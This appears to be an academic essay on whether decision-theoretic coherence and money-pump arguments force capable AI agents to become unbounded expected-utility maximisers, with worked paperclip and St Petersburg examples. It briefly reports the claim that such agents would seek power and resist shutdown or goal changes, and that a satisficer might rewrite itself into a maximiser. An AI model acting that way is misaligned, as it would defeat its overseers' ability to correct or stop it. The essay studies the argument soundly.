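# Do coherence and money-pump arguments rule out bounded or satisficing goals?

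## Bounded goals, satisficing rules and the charge of incoherence

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Their conclusion is that an agent ought to choose as if it were maximising the average value of some quantity, called utility, because an agent that chooses otherwise will sometimes throw away things it wants. Writers on AI safety have used these arguments since the late 2000s to predict how very capable AI systems would behave. The prediction is awkward for people who hope to make such systems safer by giving them limited goals, so that they get enough of something and then stop.

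Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described an agent with a target of nine paperclips. A programmer could specify that target in at least five ways, and the five resulting agents would behave differently.

### Five ways to want nine paperclips

An outcome describes everything the agent cares about in how things turn out, which here is only the number of paperclips. A gamble, also called a lottery or a prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a gamble with one outcome. An agent prefers one gamble to another if it ranks the first higher, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. For example, a 90% chance of ten paperclips and a 10% chance of none has an expected value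 of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 paperclips. An expected-utility maximiser ranks gambles by the expected value of their utilities.

Let x be the number of clips. The programmer can then choose among these designs:

1. A step utility, which is 1 if x is at least nine and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its chance of hitting the target.
2. A capped utility, min(x, 9). Each clip up to the ninth adds one unit, and further clips add nothing.
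3. A threshold rule. Utility is simply x, with no ceiling, and the agent accepts any gamble with an expected value of nine clips or more.
4. A rule that takes the first plan the agent finds to be good enough and ends the search there.
5. A rule that collects the plans that are good enough and picks one at random.

Four sample plans bring out the differences.

| Plan | Expected clips | Expected step utility | Expected capped utility | Threshold rule |
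|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 1 | 9 | accepts |
| 90% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | accepts |
| Eight clips for certain | 8 | 0 | 8 | rejects |
| One-in-a-million chance of ten million, otherwise none | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | accepts |

Both utility functions rank the certain nine clips highest, but they order the last two rows differently. Under the step utility, eight clips count as a failure, so the agent prefers the long shot, while under the capped utility eight clips are nearly as good as nine. The threshold rule accepts the long shot as readily as the certain nine. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised this problem with a more extreme case, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips, and attributed it to whether the cap is applied before or after averaging. The capped utility caps each outcome at nine before averaging, E[min(x, 9)]. An agent that averages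 first and caps afterwards, min(E[x], 9), can meet its target because of a single huge but extremely improbable outcome.

The rule that takes the first good plan and the rule that picks at random both require a test of "good enough". If both use the threshold test, one agent takes whichever of the three acceptable plans it meets first, and the other takes each with probability one third, so knowing what these agents value is not enough to predict what they will do.

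The step utility and the capped utility place the limit inside the utility function. An agent with either one always takes the best option it has, but it ranks nothing above nine clips. The threshold rule, the first-good-plan rule and the random pick place the limit on the rule of choice, so the agent may rank ten clips above nine and still settle for nine. Almost everything in the debate over limited goals depends on which kind of limit someone means, and people have used "satisficer" for both. In a comment on Armstrong's post, one critic insisted that satisfaction belongs inside the utility function. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function, meaning one whose values stay between a finite floor and ceiling, and that the rest of the disagreement was about words.

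Armstrong's reason for limiting the rule was that a ceiling on utility, though easy to write, does not make an agent stop. An agent with the step utility that is 99% sure it has nine clips can raise its expected utility by counting them again, and at 99.9% it can gain a little more by counting once more. It doesn't need a tenth clip, except perhaps as insurance, but it may keep gaining from endless checking. The threshold agent only needs to be 90% sure that it has made ten.

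### Simon's house seller

The idea of settling for good enough comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) complained that economists credited people with calculations that nobody had shown them performing in any complex choice. The simpler procedures he proposed include both a bounded goal and a satisficing rule. The bounded goal is a pay-off function with only two values. For example, a man selling his house treats $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The rule is to take the first satisfactory option when options arrive in sequence. Simon called the dividing line the aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He named the practice "satisficing" in a 1956 paper.

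Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000 even if both are very satisfactory. Part of his reply was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In an appendix, he added that a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can compute the acceptance price that maximises the expected sale price. On any given day, that price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on as well as possible. So a person who accepts the first offer above a threshold may be maximising.

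Simon wanted to describe agents with little information and little computing power. He estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position allow about 10²⁴ variations, but that a player who looks for a "good" move instead of the "best" one can get by with examining fewer than a hundred. A safety proposal, by contrast, calls for an agent that could find the best option, perhaps with little computation, but doesn't choose it. That agent's choice can't be justified by a lack of computing power, so the coherence arguments apply more strongly to it than to Simon's seller.

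### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) lists them as Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. The agent need not compute any utilities to be represented this way, as long as its preferences match those of something that does.

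Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate this even though it will end up with one of the two. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the case of someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and who neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes this from indifference. In Thornley's example, someone chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer that option. If they still prefer neither, their preferences have a gap and Completeness fails.

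Transitivity requires that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, also likes tea at least as much as water.

The independence axiom says that if an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y, it must also prefer "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any Z and any p strictly between zero and one. People often break this axiom. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adapts an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most choose the 45% chance of $5 million. This pair of choices violates independence because the second offer is the same as the first, except that the agent must first win a fair coin flip or get nothing.

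Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else. Most people prefer a dollar to nothing, and nothing to being killed. Continuity then requires them to accept some chance of death, perhaps one in many billions, to get an otherwise certain dollar. Someone who says that no chance is small enough violates the axiom, although the same person probably accepts a small risk of death when crossing a road to save a dollar on lunch.

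### From money pumps to a prediction

The usual argument for obeying these requirements is a money pump, and the simplest kind exploits a cycle of preferences among three options. In Gustafsson's version, an academic has the offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money. A dean who knows his preferences charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps the academic has his original contract back and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle. An academic who foresaw the whole scheme could refuse in time, but stronger money pumps work even on agents with foresight.

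Gustafsson calls an option a souring of another if it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The old contract minus $60 is a souring of the old contract. A dominated strategy, such as paying the dean, is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

Money pumps can also exploit preferences that aren't cyclic. Yudkowsky builds one for the Allais choices. A switch determines which of the first two gambles the person will play if a coin lands tails; if it lands heads, there is no prize. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the person prefers the certain million again and pays another penny to move the switch back.

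From cases like these, writers on AI draw a general argument, which Thornley sets out roughly as follows:

1. Unless one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

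People who use the argument typically add that such agents are likely to gather resources and power, and to fight attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

Thornley lays out the argument in order to attack its first premise, which is still disputed. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends the view that an agent can drop Independence without becoming exploitable. The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Philosophers mostly use money pumps to show what rationality requires, but the AI argument depends on a prediction about what engineers and training processes will produce. Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, lists what would have to hold for the threat of loss to make an agent change itself. The agent must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough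 to make the problem a priority. The prospect of losing must also move the agent towards coherence, rather than lead it to conclude that each trade was fine and so the loss was fine. Finally, the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

### Why limited goals are in the dock

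Researchers have kept returning to limited goals as a safety measure because a machine that stops at nine paperclips has much less reason to turn the rest of the world into paperclips. The index page *Satisficer* on the forum LessWrong lists seventeen posts from 2011 to 2024. They include Armstrong's 2015 attempts to define a limited satisficer, a 2023 post by Clément Dumas and Jobst Heitzig on learning by trial and error towards an aspiration level, and Heitzig's SatisfIA project, which aims at AI that "satisfies without overdoing it".

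If the coherence argument is right, a sufficiently capable machine may not keep a bounded goal or a satisficing rule. The limit would be another flaw that leaves the machine worse off, and the machine would lose it as it improved. Armstrong argued that an easy way for a self-improving satisficer to reach its target is to rewrite itself as a maximiser.

That worry cannot apply equally to all five paperclip agents. Yudkowsky writes that coherence "says nothing about which things to value more than others". *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes ways to score the coherence of language models' answers, likewise notes that coherence does not restrict which objective makes sense of the behaviour. An agent with the step utility or the capped utility maximises expected utility by construction, so its preferences satisfy all four axioms. It fits the argument's conclusion with its ceiling in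 place.

The agents with a limit on the rule of choice are harder to judge. The threshold agent values clips one for one, and that ranking of gambles also satisfies every axiom, but its choices don't follow the ranking, since it will accept nine clips when ten are available. One can treat the ranking as its real preferences and fault it for ignoring them, or treat its choices as the only evidence of what it prefers, in which case accepting either nine or ten looks like indifference between them. This question has to be settled before a money pump can start, because every trade in the pump relies on the agent preferring what it is offered to what it holds.

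## What expected-utility theorems say about bounded utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from a ranking of gambles. It applies in the same way whether someone inferred the ranking from an agent's choices or wrote it into the agent's code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. Suppose that an agent's ranking of all the gambles over those outcomes satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Then there is a function u, which gives each outcome ω a real number, such that for any two gambles L and M:

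L is at least as good as M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Here L(ω) is the probability of ω under L, and the sums run over all outcomes. The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions that represent the same ranking are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is positive and b is any real number.

The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences between gambles relate to one another. None of them requires the agent to prefer ten clips to nine. That requirement would have to come from a separate assumption, non-satiation, which says that the agent always prefers more of some good.

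### Reading a ceiling off an agent's preferences

The proof of the theorem shows how to find u. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) sets out the method in a version of the proof written for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent's best outcome gets a utility of 1 and its worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome x is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

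Suppose the possible outcomes are no clips, eight, nine and 1,000. An agent that values clips one for one is indifferent between nine clips and a 0.9% chance of 1,000, so nine clips get a utility of 0.009 and eight get 0.008. An agent with the capped utility is indifferent between nine clips and 1,000, so nine get 1. It is also indifferent between eight clips and an 8/9 chance of nine, so eight get 8/9. With the step utility, nine clips get 1 and eight get 0. The utilities are assigned by the same method in all three cases, so the ceiling comes from the agent's preferences.

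The recipe also puts every utility between 0 and 1, even for the agent that values every additional clip equally. A utility function over finitely many outcomes is always bounded, because it has a highest and a lowest value. Boundedness restricts an agent's preferences only when there are infinitely many outcomes. Leonard Savage's rival axioms do force utility to be bounded, and they do so through gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

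The step utility satisfies Continuity even though it jumps at nine clips. The axiom is about small changes in probability, and under the step utility a slightly higher chance of nine clips is always slightly better.

An agent with a ceiling is indifferent between many outcomes, so the wording of Continuity matters. The standard axiom applies only when the agent strictly ranks three gambles. It requires that some mixture of the best and the worst beat the middle one, and that some other mixture lose to it. Li's formal version also applies when the middle gamble ties with the best. For example, the best gamble could be ten clips, the middle nine and the worst zero. The capped agent is indifferent between ten and nine, so no mixture of ten clips and zero clips beats nine, and the agent violates Li's axiom. But so does every agent that strictly prefers one gamble to another. The preferred gamble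 can serve as both the best and the middle one, and by Independence no mixture of it with something worse beats it. Taken literally, Li's axioms therefore fit only an agent that is indifferent between all gambles. The standard theorem avoids this problem and allows the capped agent's ties, because its Continuity axiom covers only strict rankings.

### Nine clips or a chance of a thousand

Suppose an agent can have nine clips for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,000 clips and otherwise none.

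| Utility function | Nine clips for certain | 10% chance of 1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 9 | 100 | the gamble |
| Capped, min(x, 9) | 9 | 0.9 | nine clips |
| Step, 1 if x ≥ 9 | 1 | 0.1 | nine clips |

All three agents satisfy the four axioms, as does any agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever the shape of its utility function u. Completeness and Transitivity hold because the agent is comparing real numbers. Independence holds because a gamble that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z has expected utility p·EU(X) + (1 − p)·EU(Z), where EU(X) is the expected utility of gamble X. Replacing X with Y leaves the Z term unchanged, so whichever of X and Y was better before the mixing is still better after it. Continuity holds because this sum changes smoothly with p.

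So turning down a gamble with an average of 100 clips is not a mistake in itself. The average matters to the linear agent because of what that agent values. Li notes that an agent is cautious if its utility function flattens as it rises, and seeks risk if the function steepens. An agent with the capped utility is always cautious, since it never prefers a gamble to getting the gamble's average number of clips for certain. An agent with the step utility is cautious about losing nine clips it already has, but reckless when it has fewer than nine.

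The capped agent also can't be a linear agent that is restraining itself, because u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Stretching and shifting a straight line never flattens part of it, so min(x, 9) and x represent different preferences.

A utility function can also have a ceiling that the agent never reaches. Under u(x) = x/(x + 9), every extra clip adds utility, so the agent always wants more, but its utility never reaches 1. Nine certain clips have a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.099, so this agent also takes the nine clips. An argument that relies on an agent always wanting more can therefore apply to some agents with bounded utility and not to others.

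### Capping before or after the average

A designer who wants an agent to settle for a level t of some utility U can cap each outcome before averaging, E[min(U, t)], or cap only the average, min(E[U], t). The two methods give the same value to a certain outcome. Capping first never gives a gamble a higher value than capping afterwards, and it gives a lower one whenever the gamble has possible outcomes both below and above t. In the example above, with U as the number of clips and t = 9, capping first gives the 10% chance of 1,000 clips a value of 0.9. Capping afterwards gives it a value of 9, the same as nine clips for certain.

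Maximising E[min(U, t)] is coherent because min(U, t) is itself a utility function, so the check above covers it. Maximising min(E[U], t) can be incoherent because it caps the average rather than each outcome. If U is the number of clips and t = 9, an agent that ranks gambles this way prefers nine certain clips to eight. If each option is then mixed with 1,000 clips on a fair coin flip, the averages become 504.5 and 504. Both are capped at 9, so the agent is indifferent, which violates Independence. This problem arises only when some outcome is worth more than t. Otherwise, the cap never takes effect and the two formulas are the same.

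*Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, a question on an online forum, describes a satisficer that searches for actions with an expected utility above a threshold and takes the first one it finds. The questioner points out that maximising E[min(U, t)] does not reproduce this behaviour, because the result is another maximiser with the usual alignment problems. A respondent adds that even min(E[U], t) does not fully capture satisficing. An expected-utility maximiser compares the available options, but a satisficer only has to find one that passes the threshold. If every option passes, the definition doesn't determine which one the satisficer takes, so a satisficing rule may not supply the ranking that the theorem needs.

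The questioner is right that a capped maximiser is still a maximiser. Like Armstrong's agent that keeps recounting its clips, it will choose a far more elaborate and disruptive plan to raise its chance of nine clips from 99% to 99.9%. The two plans differ by only 0.081 in expected capped utility, but the agent has no reason to treat that gap as negligible, because multiplying u by a million turns it into 81,000 without changing any preference. The agent will pass up the improvement only if its utility function also penalises something the better plan involves more of, such as effort or damage.

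### Any behaviour maximises something

So far the outcomes have been numbers of clips, but Levine suggests they could be trajectories, complete records of what happens and what the agent does. A utility function over trajectories can score how an agent chose as well as what it got.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this freedom to argue against the claim that coherence makes an advanced AI dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarises his argument as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so a system that maximises some utility function is not necessarily pursuing a goal.

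We can build the required utility function for an agent that takes the first good-enough plan. At each step, the agent scores 1 if it does what its rule dictates given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Over a hundred steps, following the rule scores 100 and any departure scores less. If a departure could make the run longer, the function should also give zero for every step after the first departure. Otherwise, an agent that broke its rule once to prevent a shutdown might lose one point and gain fifty. The function also works for a rule that picks at random among good-enough plans, if every good-enough pick scores 1. The random pick is then one of many equally good choices, although the function no longer determines how often the agent makes each one.

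On this reading every satisficing rule is coherent, but so is all other behaviour, so being coherent does little to defend satisficing. The academic who pays a dean $60 to get his own contract back is maximising a function that ranks that sequence of swaps above all others. If outcomes are whole histories, holding the contract after three swaps is a different outcome from holding it before any. The academic therefore never faces the same choice twice, and his choices can't contradict each other. AI Impacts makes the same point about any history of behaviour, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extends it to an "agent" that does nothing.

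### Does the trivial description predict anything?

The reply to Shah accepts that his argument is sound, but objects that such a utility function can't be used to predict anything. It borrows Shah's example of a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitching actually causes and 0 to anything else. This doesn't help predict the next twitch, because one has to know the behaviour before writing the function down.

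The reply proposes that a system is directed at a goal if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. The best way can mean the one that takes the least work. A person can predict a chess program's next move far more easily by thinking about how to win than by working through its code by hand. The best way can also mean the shortest program that makes the predictions. For a robot that only twitches, a program that prints "twitch" again and again is shorter than one that models the whole world and then picks the twitch with the highest utility, and it predicts the robot equally well. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed constant.

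Shah answered that he had suggested something similar himself, but that passing the test doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and nobody needs to worry that laptops will take over the world. He also thought the reply was compatible with his aim of getting people to base arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation. Another commenter argued that applying the test to a proposed AI system requires working out how the system would behave, and by then one could check directly whether it would deceive people.

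The test may be a poor measure of danger, but it helps distinguish limited agents. "It maximises E[min(x, 9)]" is a short description that predicts how the capped agent will choose among gambles it hasn't yet been offered. For the agent that takes the first good-enough plan, the short description is that rule plus the order in which the agent comes across plans. Describing this agent as maximising a utility function over histories requires the same rule and adds a maximiser. The forum questioner rejected a function of this kind because it was not compact, and asked for one of intermediate complexity, adding that its existence would make alignment look harder. None of the answers supplied one. One may still exist, but for now the claim that satisficers are secretly maximisers rests on the trivial construction.

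### Restricting what the agent can care about

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that stronger conclusions about utility maximisers typically need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions an agent may have. Suppose, for example, that the academic's utility can depend only on his final contract and his final bank balance. His three swaps leave him with the same contract and $60 less, so if he values money, they can't maximise his utility.

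The capped utility and the step utility satisfy the same restriction, since both depend only on the final number of clips. Under it, a satisficing agent that takes nine clips when it meets nine first, and ten when it meets ten first, must count as indifferent between them. Independence then requires the agent to treat nine and ten clips as interchangeable inside every gamble, and whether it does so depends on the details of its rule. To rule out the capped agent, one would also have to assume non-satiation, which is just the assumption that the agent's goal has no ceiling it can reach.

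Only facts about an agent can justify restricting its preferences. Levine suggests two such facts. Competition may eliminate agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. Levine adds that trained agents often do not end up pursuing the reward itself, especially in conditions unlike those of training. Even if they did, a reward that stopped rising at nine clips would give them no reason to make a tenth.

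Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is also difficult because its behaviour depends on its beliefs. Suppose an agent turns down an offer of ten clips and keeps nine. It may have a ceiling at nine, or it may want as many clips as possible and suspect that the offer is a fraud. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that recovers an agent's beliefs from its choices when its utility function is known. For example, if an agent choosing between two medical treatments wants only to cure the patient, the point at which it switches from one to the other reveals how effective it thinks they are. When both the goal and the beliefs are unknown, Levine writes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two, and observation can't determine which is correct without further assumptions.

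The theorem does establish that the capped and step utilities are consistent. Steele and Stefánsson's encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate. Other kinds of limits are equally permissible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that one can often model existing systems, such as theorem provers and robot vacuums, as having utility functions that cover only a limited task and time, which gives them no incentive to keep running afterwards.

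Whether advanced systems will have utility functions like these, or any stable utility function, is an empirical question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms. Real agents may therefore have to approximate or do something else. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. We can't infer the strength of that pressure from a representation theorem.

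## Infinite gambles and the case against unbounded utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which deal with gambles that have finitely many possible outcomes, allow utility to be bounded but don't require it. When gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, similar coherence arguments count against agents with unbounded utility, such as the one that values every additional clip equally, but not against the agent whose utility is capped.

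### A ticket worth more than anything it can pay

The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. A ticket pays $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a buyer named Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their average payoff. She also prefers any gamble that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. To price the ticket, Lin first considers a version that pays nothing if the first n flips all land tails. Its average payoff in dollars is

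½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n.

The full ticket never pays less than this version and may pay more, so it is worth more than n dollars to Lin. Since n can be any number, the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum of money. But the prize is a finite sum whichever flip ends the game, so the ticket is worth more to her than every prize it can pay.

Allowing infinite utilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Lin owned a painting that she valued above every finite sum. She would refuse to swap it for the ticket, because the ticket is sure to pay only a finite sum. An infinite price is therefore too high, and since every finite price is too low, no utility matches the ticket.

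Agents with bounded utility can easily value the ticket. Suppose it pays in paperclips and the agent's utility from x clips is min(x, 9). The prizes of two, four and eight clips each contribute 1 to the expected utility, and the one-in-eight chance of a larger prize contributes 9/8. The total is 4.125, so the agent would give up four clips for the ticket but not five. An agent with utility x/(x + 9) always wants more clips, and it values the ticket at about 4.2 clips.

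### How Lin loses $50

Lin now holds ticket A. A stranger in another town offers her $100 and ticket B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for it. The trip costs $50. Before anyone knows how either coin landed, the tickets are equally good, so Lin makes the trip because she would gain $50 overall.

On the stranger's porch, Lin checks her phone and learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth flip. B is worth $16, so the swap would bring her $116. She still doesn't know how A turned out, so it is worth more to her than any sum of money. She keeps A and goes home $50 poorer.

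She would have done the same whatever she had learned, because B was certain to pay a finite sum. So she was bound to end the trip with a worse version of what she already had. She could have stayed at home, and no other strategy dominates staying at home.

If Lin had foreseen that she would refuse the swap, she wouldn't have gone. Russell and Isaacs therefore add a version that also works against agents with foresight. This time the stranger is coming to Lin, and she can pay $50 to prevent the visit. If he comes, he will tell her how A turned out and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she will accept, because A will have turned out to be worth only a finite sum. So the visit would leave her with B minus $100, while preventing it would leave her with A minus $50. She prefers A minus $50, so she pays. But she could have kept A for free by letting the stranger come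 and refusing the swap. Lin could avoid this loss by sticking to a plan she no longer wanted to follow, but Russell and Isaacs regard that as giving up on decision theory.

### The countable principles

Lin's trouble is that her preferences before she learns something don't fit the preferences she is certain to have afterwards. The statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle rules this out when the agent might learn one of finitely many things. Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle extends it to an endless list of possibilities, where exactly one must be true and each must have a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each possibility, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one of them, then B is strictly better overall.

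Whatever the result of ticket A, Lin prefers ticket B, and whatever the result of B, she prefers A. So the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

Countable Independence is the same idea for gambles with known probabilities. Take two lists of gambles, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, and probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. If every Yᵢ is at least as good as the matching Xᵢ, then

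Σ pᵢYᵢ is at least as good as Σ pᵢXᵢ,

where Σ pᵢYᵢ is the gamble that gives Yᵢ with probability pᵢ. It is strictly better if some Yᵢ with a positive probability is strictly better than its Xᵢ. The ordinary Independence axiom gives this result only for finite lists.

Under Countable Independence, no gamble can be better than all of its own outcomes. Let the Xᵢ be the prizes of a St Petersburg ticket, and let every Yᵢ be the ticket itself. Mixing the prizes according to their probabilities gives the ticket, and so does mixing copies of the ticket. Because the ticket is better than every prize, Countable Independence implies that it is better than itself, which is impossible. The same problem arises for any agent whose utilities are real numbers with no upper limit, whatever it cares about, because one can always build such a gamble from outcomes whose utility at least doubles at each step.

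Russell and Isaacs argue for the countable principles by analogy with the finite ones. Agents that violate finite Independence also choose dominated strategies after learning something new. Lin's case differs only in that she learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs consider such questions normal, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see when they look out of the window.

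They also appeal to the value of advice. If a friend shares your beliefs and values and then learns more, you should do as the friend recommends. But suppose Lin's friend has seen how B turned out. Whatever the result, the friend will tell her to keep A, even though Lin would rather commit to the swap now.

Someone who rejects these arguments can consistently reject the countable principles, but also gives up two of the main reasons for accepting finite Independence. Anyone who uses money pumps to criticise satisficers will therefore find the analogy hard to reject.

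### Infinite utilities are still allowed

Countable Independence doesn't quite require bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers the park to home, but she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. She compares gambles first by their chance of the aquarium, and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy Countable Independence, but they violate Continuity, so real-valued utilities can't represent them.

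Countable Independence does rule out an endless sequence of gambles, each at least twice as good as the one before relative to some fixed baseline. Russell and Isaacs call the condition that no such sequence exists Limitedness. For any agent with complete and transitive preferences, Limitedness and finite Independence together are equivalent to Countable Independence. Such an agent can rank some goods infinitely far above others, but its utility must be bounded at each level, and the levels can't go upwards without end. If the agent also satisfies Continuity, its utilities are real numbers, so they must be bounded. The exception for infinitely better goods doesn't help Lin, since no sum of money is infinitely better to her than a smaller one.

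### The result about Savage's axioms

Savage's axioms, published in 1954, derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the axioms imply bounded utility, as Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. A footnote in the 1972 edition of Savage's book acknowledges the result.

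The argument relies mostly on the seventh axiom, P7. Part of it requires that if no outcome of one option is better than a second option, then the first option as a whole is no better either.

Lin compares a St Petersburg ticket with an improved ticket, which is identical except that its lowest prize is $3 instead of $2. Lin considers every prize of the improved ticket worse than the original ticket, because every prize is a finite sum. By P7, the improved ticket is therefore no better than the original. But the two differ only if the first flip lands heads, in which case the improved ticket pays a dollar more, so Savage's other axioms make it strictly better. If Lin's utility had an upper bound, some of the prizes would be better than the original ticket, and P7 would not apply.

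Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and notes that extending expected utility to infinite lists of outcomes requires a further axiom, the "at least as good" half of Countable Independence. The comparison of the two tickets shows that this half, combined with the other four axioms, is enough to rule out unbounded utility.

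Wakker argues that P7 rules out unbounded utility only because Savage also requires the agent to rank every option that anyone could describe, including St Petersburg tickets. Wakker drops that requirement, keeps Savage's other axioms, and obtains a theory that allows unbounded utility.

### Leaving the ticket out

In *Unbounded Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1975) had also restricted the gambles, giving axioms for an agent that ranks only those with finite expected utility. Such gambles can still have infinitely many outcomes. For example, a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first flip, $2 if on the second, $3 if on the third, and so on, has an average payoff of $2.

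Wakker tests whether a gamble is acceptable by cutting off its largest prizes. With the milder ticket, a high enough cut lowers the average by less than a penny. The St Petersburg ticket fails this test because each possible flip adds a dollar to the average, and infinitely many flips lie beyond any cut.

The restriction is hard to maintain in an uncertain world. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a St Petersburg ticket is worth more to Lin than any sum of money, since a billion times any sum is still finite. To stay within the theory, she must be certain that none of her options could lead to such a gamble. If she isn't, the theory doesn't rank her options, and she has the kind of gap in her preferences that Completeness forbids.

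In practice, infinite gambles pose little threat to an agent with unbounded utility. Nobody can honour a St Petersburg ticket without unlimited funds, and an AI system that never encounters a similar gamble loses nothing by being vulnerable to one. Lin's argument therefore gives little reason to expect training to produce agents with bounded utility.

### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. According to the blog post *Trust in Bayes*, the philosopher Vann McGee argued that one can be made against anyone whose utility is unbounded. We can build a simple book of this kind for Lin from a single coin, flipped until it lands heads:

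| Bet | Lin loses | Lin wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the first heads is on flip 1 | $3 if it is on flip 2 |
| 2 | $4 if the first heads is on flip 2 | $9 if it is on flip 3 |
| 3 | $10 if the first heads is on flip 3 | $21 if it is on flip 4 |

The list continues without end. Each prize is a dollar more than twice the loss in the same bet, and each new loss is a dollar more than the previous prize. Losing a bet is twice as likely as winning it, so every bet has a positive expected value. But if Lin accepts them all, she is certain to lose exactly $1. If the first heads comes on flip 3, for example, she wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third. The stakes must grow without limit, so the same method doesn't work on an agent whose utility is bounded.

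Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reply that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, and take this as evidence that reasonable utility functions may be unbounded. One reason they give is that the agent may have no best plan. Lin can improve any selection that leaves out a bet by adding that bet, yet accepting all the bets is worse than accepting none. Every plan is therefore worse than some other plan, so she can hardly be blamed for choosing one that is. Russell and Isaacs answer that this doesn't excuse Lin's trip, since nothing dominates staying at home.

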